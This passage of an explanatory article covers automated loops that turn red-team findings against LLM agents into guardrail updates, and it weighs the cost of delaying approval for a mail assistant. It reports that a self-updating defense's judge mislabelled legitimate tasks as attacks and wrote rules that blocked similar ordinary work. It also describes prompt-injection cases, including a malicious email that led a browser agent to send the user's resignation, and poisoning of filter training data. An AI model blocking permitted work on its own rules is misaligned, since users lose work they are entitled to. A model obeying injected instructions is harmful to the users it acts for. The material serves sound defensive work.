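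In another method, a language model wrote text-matching rules. These also worked well on familiar attacks but considerably less well on altered ones. A filter for "current price list" would probably have the same weakness.

After retraining, the classifier refused only slightly more harmless prompts. However, those prompts came from the same collection as its harmless training examples, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge partly explains the result. They had also prepared the altered attacks in advance, so nobody tried to get past the updated filter by trial and error.

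They consider rapid response most suitable when each failure does little harm, because the developer usually has to see a successful attack first. A red-team finding can supply that example before anyone suffers a loss.

Later work has made such updates faster and more automatic. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) needed a median of two update steps to reach its best defence rate against a new jailbreak. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) collects attacks from popular public datasets and new research papers, for example once a week. The source of the examples matters because, according to *Rapid Poison* (2026), attackers who control even a small share of them can corrupt the resulting filter.

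### Loops that developers and vendors already run

OpenAI uses an automated loop to protect Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes these steps:

1. OpenAI trains a language model to write injections, using reinforcement learning.
2. This attacking model tries each idea in a simulator and receives a full record of the browser agent's reasoning and actions. It revises the text several times before choosing a final attack.
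3. OpenAI trains a new version of the browser agent on attacks that currently succeed, and uses the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards.
4. It releases the new version to users.

In one attack the loop found, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a malicious email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The attacking model also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

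By December 2025, OpenAI had released a retrained agent to all Atlas users. The company published no attack success rates before or after the update, so outsiders can't judge how much the retraining helped. The method may well work, because SecPO also searched for attacks during training and resisted later adaptive attacks far better than Meta-SecAlign.

Promptfoo advertises guardrails that "continuously" learn from red-team findings, and its earlier documentation described automatic updates. According to the current documentation, a user starts each update by hand. The software drafts policies from successful attacks, and the user tests them and chooses which to save. The resulting guardrail can allow, log, warn about or block a request.

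According to Promptfoo, these guardrails block only patterns similar to known weaknesses. The software also doesn't use red-team scans to generate policies for tool calls, although users can add these policies manually. For the mail assistant, the automatic part of the loop would therefore produce another text filter and leave the sending tool unchanged.

The most detailed evidence from a live product concerns jailbreaks and harmful content. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has used a system called SESG to update its guardrail since April 2026. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how it works:

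1. Sangfor's staff confirm that the guardrail has missed a new kind of threat and supply at least 30 examples.
2. Language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training texts, and a second program checks them.
3. The system selects the most useful texts and retrains the guardrail, starting each time from the original base model. A bad update therefore leaves nothing behind when Sangfor discards it.
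4. The new version qualifies for release if its F1 score is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Otherwise, the system trains it further or writes new data. After two failures, staff take over.

An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. The old manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models generated poor training data.

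Ming and colleagues tested the updated guardrail on real traffic held out of training and on attacks reproduced from three research papers. F1 scores on the reproduced attacks were between 92% and 97%. The mix of training texts mattered, as it did for the retrained judges. When the researchers trained only on texts that were difficult for the old guardrail, the F1 score fell by about nine points in both cases they tried.

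Sangfor's release test has no separate limit on false positives. In two of the published cases, the updated guardrail wrongly flagged 1.5% and 1.7% of harmless texts. At 1.5%, the mail assistant would get about 1,500 false alarms a day, though its ordinary mail may be easier to classify than Sangfor's test cases. The researchers also don't report testing the new version against an attacker who adapts to it.

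### Removing the reviewer altogether

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that updates its own rules without human approval. After each task, a judge model reads the full record. If the judge decides an attack succeeded, a language model writes a general rule about what to check and how to respond. The software later adds the most relevant rules to the agent's system prompt.

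On AgentDojo, this reduced the success rate of fixed injections from 49.0% to 0.42%, and the agent completed as many ordinary tasks as before. The defense started with no rules and added them during the test, so by the time later attacks arrived, it already had rules written after similar ones. The researchers used adaptive attacks only for jailbreaks, where the success rate of one such attack fell from 50% to 7.8%.

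Another of their experiments helps to show what a firm would lose by reviewing the rules. They let the agent learn from the first 100 harmful requests, then stopped all updates while the attacks continued. In total, 13.4% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 23.4% without the defence and 9.4% when the agent kept learning, so the frozen rules achieved about 70% of the reduction that continued learning did.

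Continued learning also made the agent worse at harmless tasks. On a separate set of these, it scored 66.9% without the rules, 64.7% with frozen rules and 63.1% when it kept learning. The judge sometimes mistook a legitimate task for an attack, and the resulting rule blocked similar work. A person reviewing new rules might have caught some of these mistakes. Le and colleagues warn against using their system as a substitute for human oversight where the stakes are high.

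The table compares the approval and testing in each loop.

| Loop | Who approves the change | Tests before release | New attacks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid response | Nobody, in an experiment | Threshold set to keep the old refusal rate | Altered versions, prepared in advance |
| Atlas | Not stated | Not stated | Further automated attacks, without published results |
| Promptfoo's guardrails | The user who saves the policy | The user's own trials, with up to 50 known examples | The next scan, if the user runs one |
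| SESG | Staff confirm the threat, then fixed scores decide whether the version qualifies | New and earlier threats | Reproduced attacks, none adaptive |
| Self-Evolving Defense | Nobody | None described | Adaptive jailbreaks, but only fixed injections |

Ming and colleagues also mention a release review without describing it, so a person may still check Sangfor's updates at the end. They keep the confirmation at the start because it makes the loop harder to corrupt.

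### Thirteen leaks or 1,400 blocked messages

Suppose the manager of the mail system takes 14 days to approve a rule. If all 10 daily attacks use the found method and 9% succeed, the delay costs about 13 leaks:

14 × 10 × 0.09 = 12.6

An automatic rule could start on the first day. If it adds 0.1 percentage points to the false positive rate, it will block about 1,400 harmless messages over the same period:

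14 × 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,400

Even if the rule stops every attack, it blocks about 111 harmless messages for each leak it prevents. The rule is therefore worth installing only if a leak costs the firm more than about 111 times as much as a blocked message. The table assumes that each blocked message costs $5, or $7,000 in total.

| Cost of one leak | Loss prevented if the rule stops every attack | Loss prevented if it stops half | Cheaper choice |
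|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1,260 | $630 | Wait |
| $1,000 | $12,600 | $6,300 | Install only if the rule stops more than 56% of attacks |
| $50,000 | $630,000 | $315,000 | Install |

The cost of a block depends on what the application does with the message. If it moves the message to a folder where the employee can release it, each block might cost 50 cents. The total would then fall to $700, and a rule that stopped every attack would be worthwhile even if a leak cost only $100.

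A longer delay increases how much the firm loses by choosing wrongly, but it doesn't change which choice is better, because leaks and blocked messages both increase with time. The firm loses a lot if a good rule waits through a long approval process, or if a bad rule takes effect automatically and nobody reviews it.

The 13-leak figure also assumes that every attacker already uses the method. If only one of the 10 daily injections uses it, the delay causes about 1.3 leaks, and a leak would have to do about 1,100 times as much harm as a blocked message to justify enforcing the rule immediately. If no attacker uses it yet, the rule blocks 1,400 messages without preventing any leaks. The firm can search its past mail for the method before deciding.

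The false positive rate is uncertain too. If the tool tests the rule on 3,000 harmless messages and three trigger it, the measured rate is 0.1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.29%. Over 14 days, the rule could block from 480 to 4,100 harmless messages.

### Faster options that keep an approver

The enforcement service can reduce this uncertainty within hours by running the proposed rule on a day's stored mail and counting the matches. A classifier as fast as the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 would need about 2.6 hours for 100,000 messages, and the firm could expect 0.1 leaks in that time. If 100 harmless messages matched, the interval would narrow to between 0.08% and 0.12%. One day's mail may still be unrepresentative, for example if most invoices arrive at the end of the month.

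The red-team tool receives only the counts, so it still needs no access to employees' mail.

In alert-only mode, a guardrail flags new messages without blocking them, much like the simulation mode of intrusion detection systems. Redpanda's *Guardrail Policy Reference* describes such a setting. If attackers were already using the method, a week of alerts would let about six leaks through, so this option is better suited to a weakness that nobody has exploited yet.

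During an attack, the firm could use a narrow emergency rule that expires even if the manager forgets about it. For 72 hours, the rule might hold outside messages that closely match the four successful versions. Even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would hold only about 300 harmless messages. The tool must not be able to renew the rule, or the rule could become permanent without anyone approving it.

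Automatic rollback limits the damage if the trial was misleading. If the expected number of matches is 100 a day, the service could withdraw the rule after 150 and notify the manager. A count that high would be very unlikely to occur by chance if the matches were independent. But an attacker could get the rule withdrawn by sending many harmless messages that match it. Rollback also doesn't detect missed attacks, or a few blocks that include an important order.

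The emergency rule would still need someone's approval, which may be slow at night or on a weekend. The owner of the system can give it beforehand by authorising a limited type of change. For the mail assistant, the manager might allow the enforcement service to install a rule without asking if

- attackers are already using the method,
- the rule only holds messages and expires after 72 hours,
- a trial on a full day's mail matches no more than 0.1% of harmless messages,
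- an independent tester's new attacks show that the rule stops at least half of them, and
- all emergency rules together hold no more than 200 messages a day.

The last condition limits the build-up of held messages when several rules run at once.

These designs differ in how well they keep finding a weakness separate from enforcing a fix.

| Design | Does it preserve the separation? |
|---|---|
| Trial on logged traffic | Yes, because no live message changes |
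| Alert-only running | Yes, if the enforcement service runs the rule and the tool can't switch it to blocking |
| Expiring emergency rule | Only if someone other than the tool approves it, at the time or in advance |
| Automatic rollback | Not by itself, because the tool could still have installed the rule |
| Prior authorisation | Yes, if the owner sets the limits and a separate service checks them |

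Prior authorisation means the manager doesn't review each change. It still addresses most of the six reasons for separation, because the owner judges the drawbacks in advance, someone else tests the rule, and the red-team tool has no write access. The rule may not fix the underlying problem, so the manager still has to choose a permanent fix.

Under these conditions, a finding can reasonably lead to a temporary block without waiting for a person. Suppose the checks take three hours and the emergency rule then stops half of the attacks for three days. The firm could expect about 1.5 leaks and up to 300 held messages in that time, after which the manager removes the sending tool from summary tasks.

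If the manager misses the deadline, the rule expires and the leaks return to 0.9 a day. If a leak is much worse for a firm than an interruption, the firm can agree beforehand that the enforcement service will remove the sending tool from summary tasks when the rule expires and keep it out until the manager decides.
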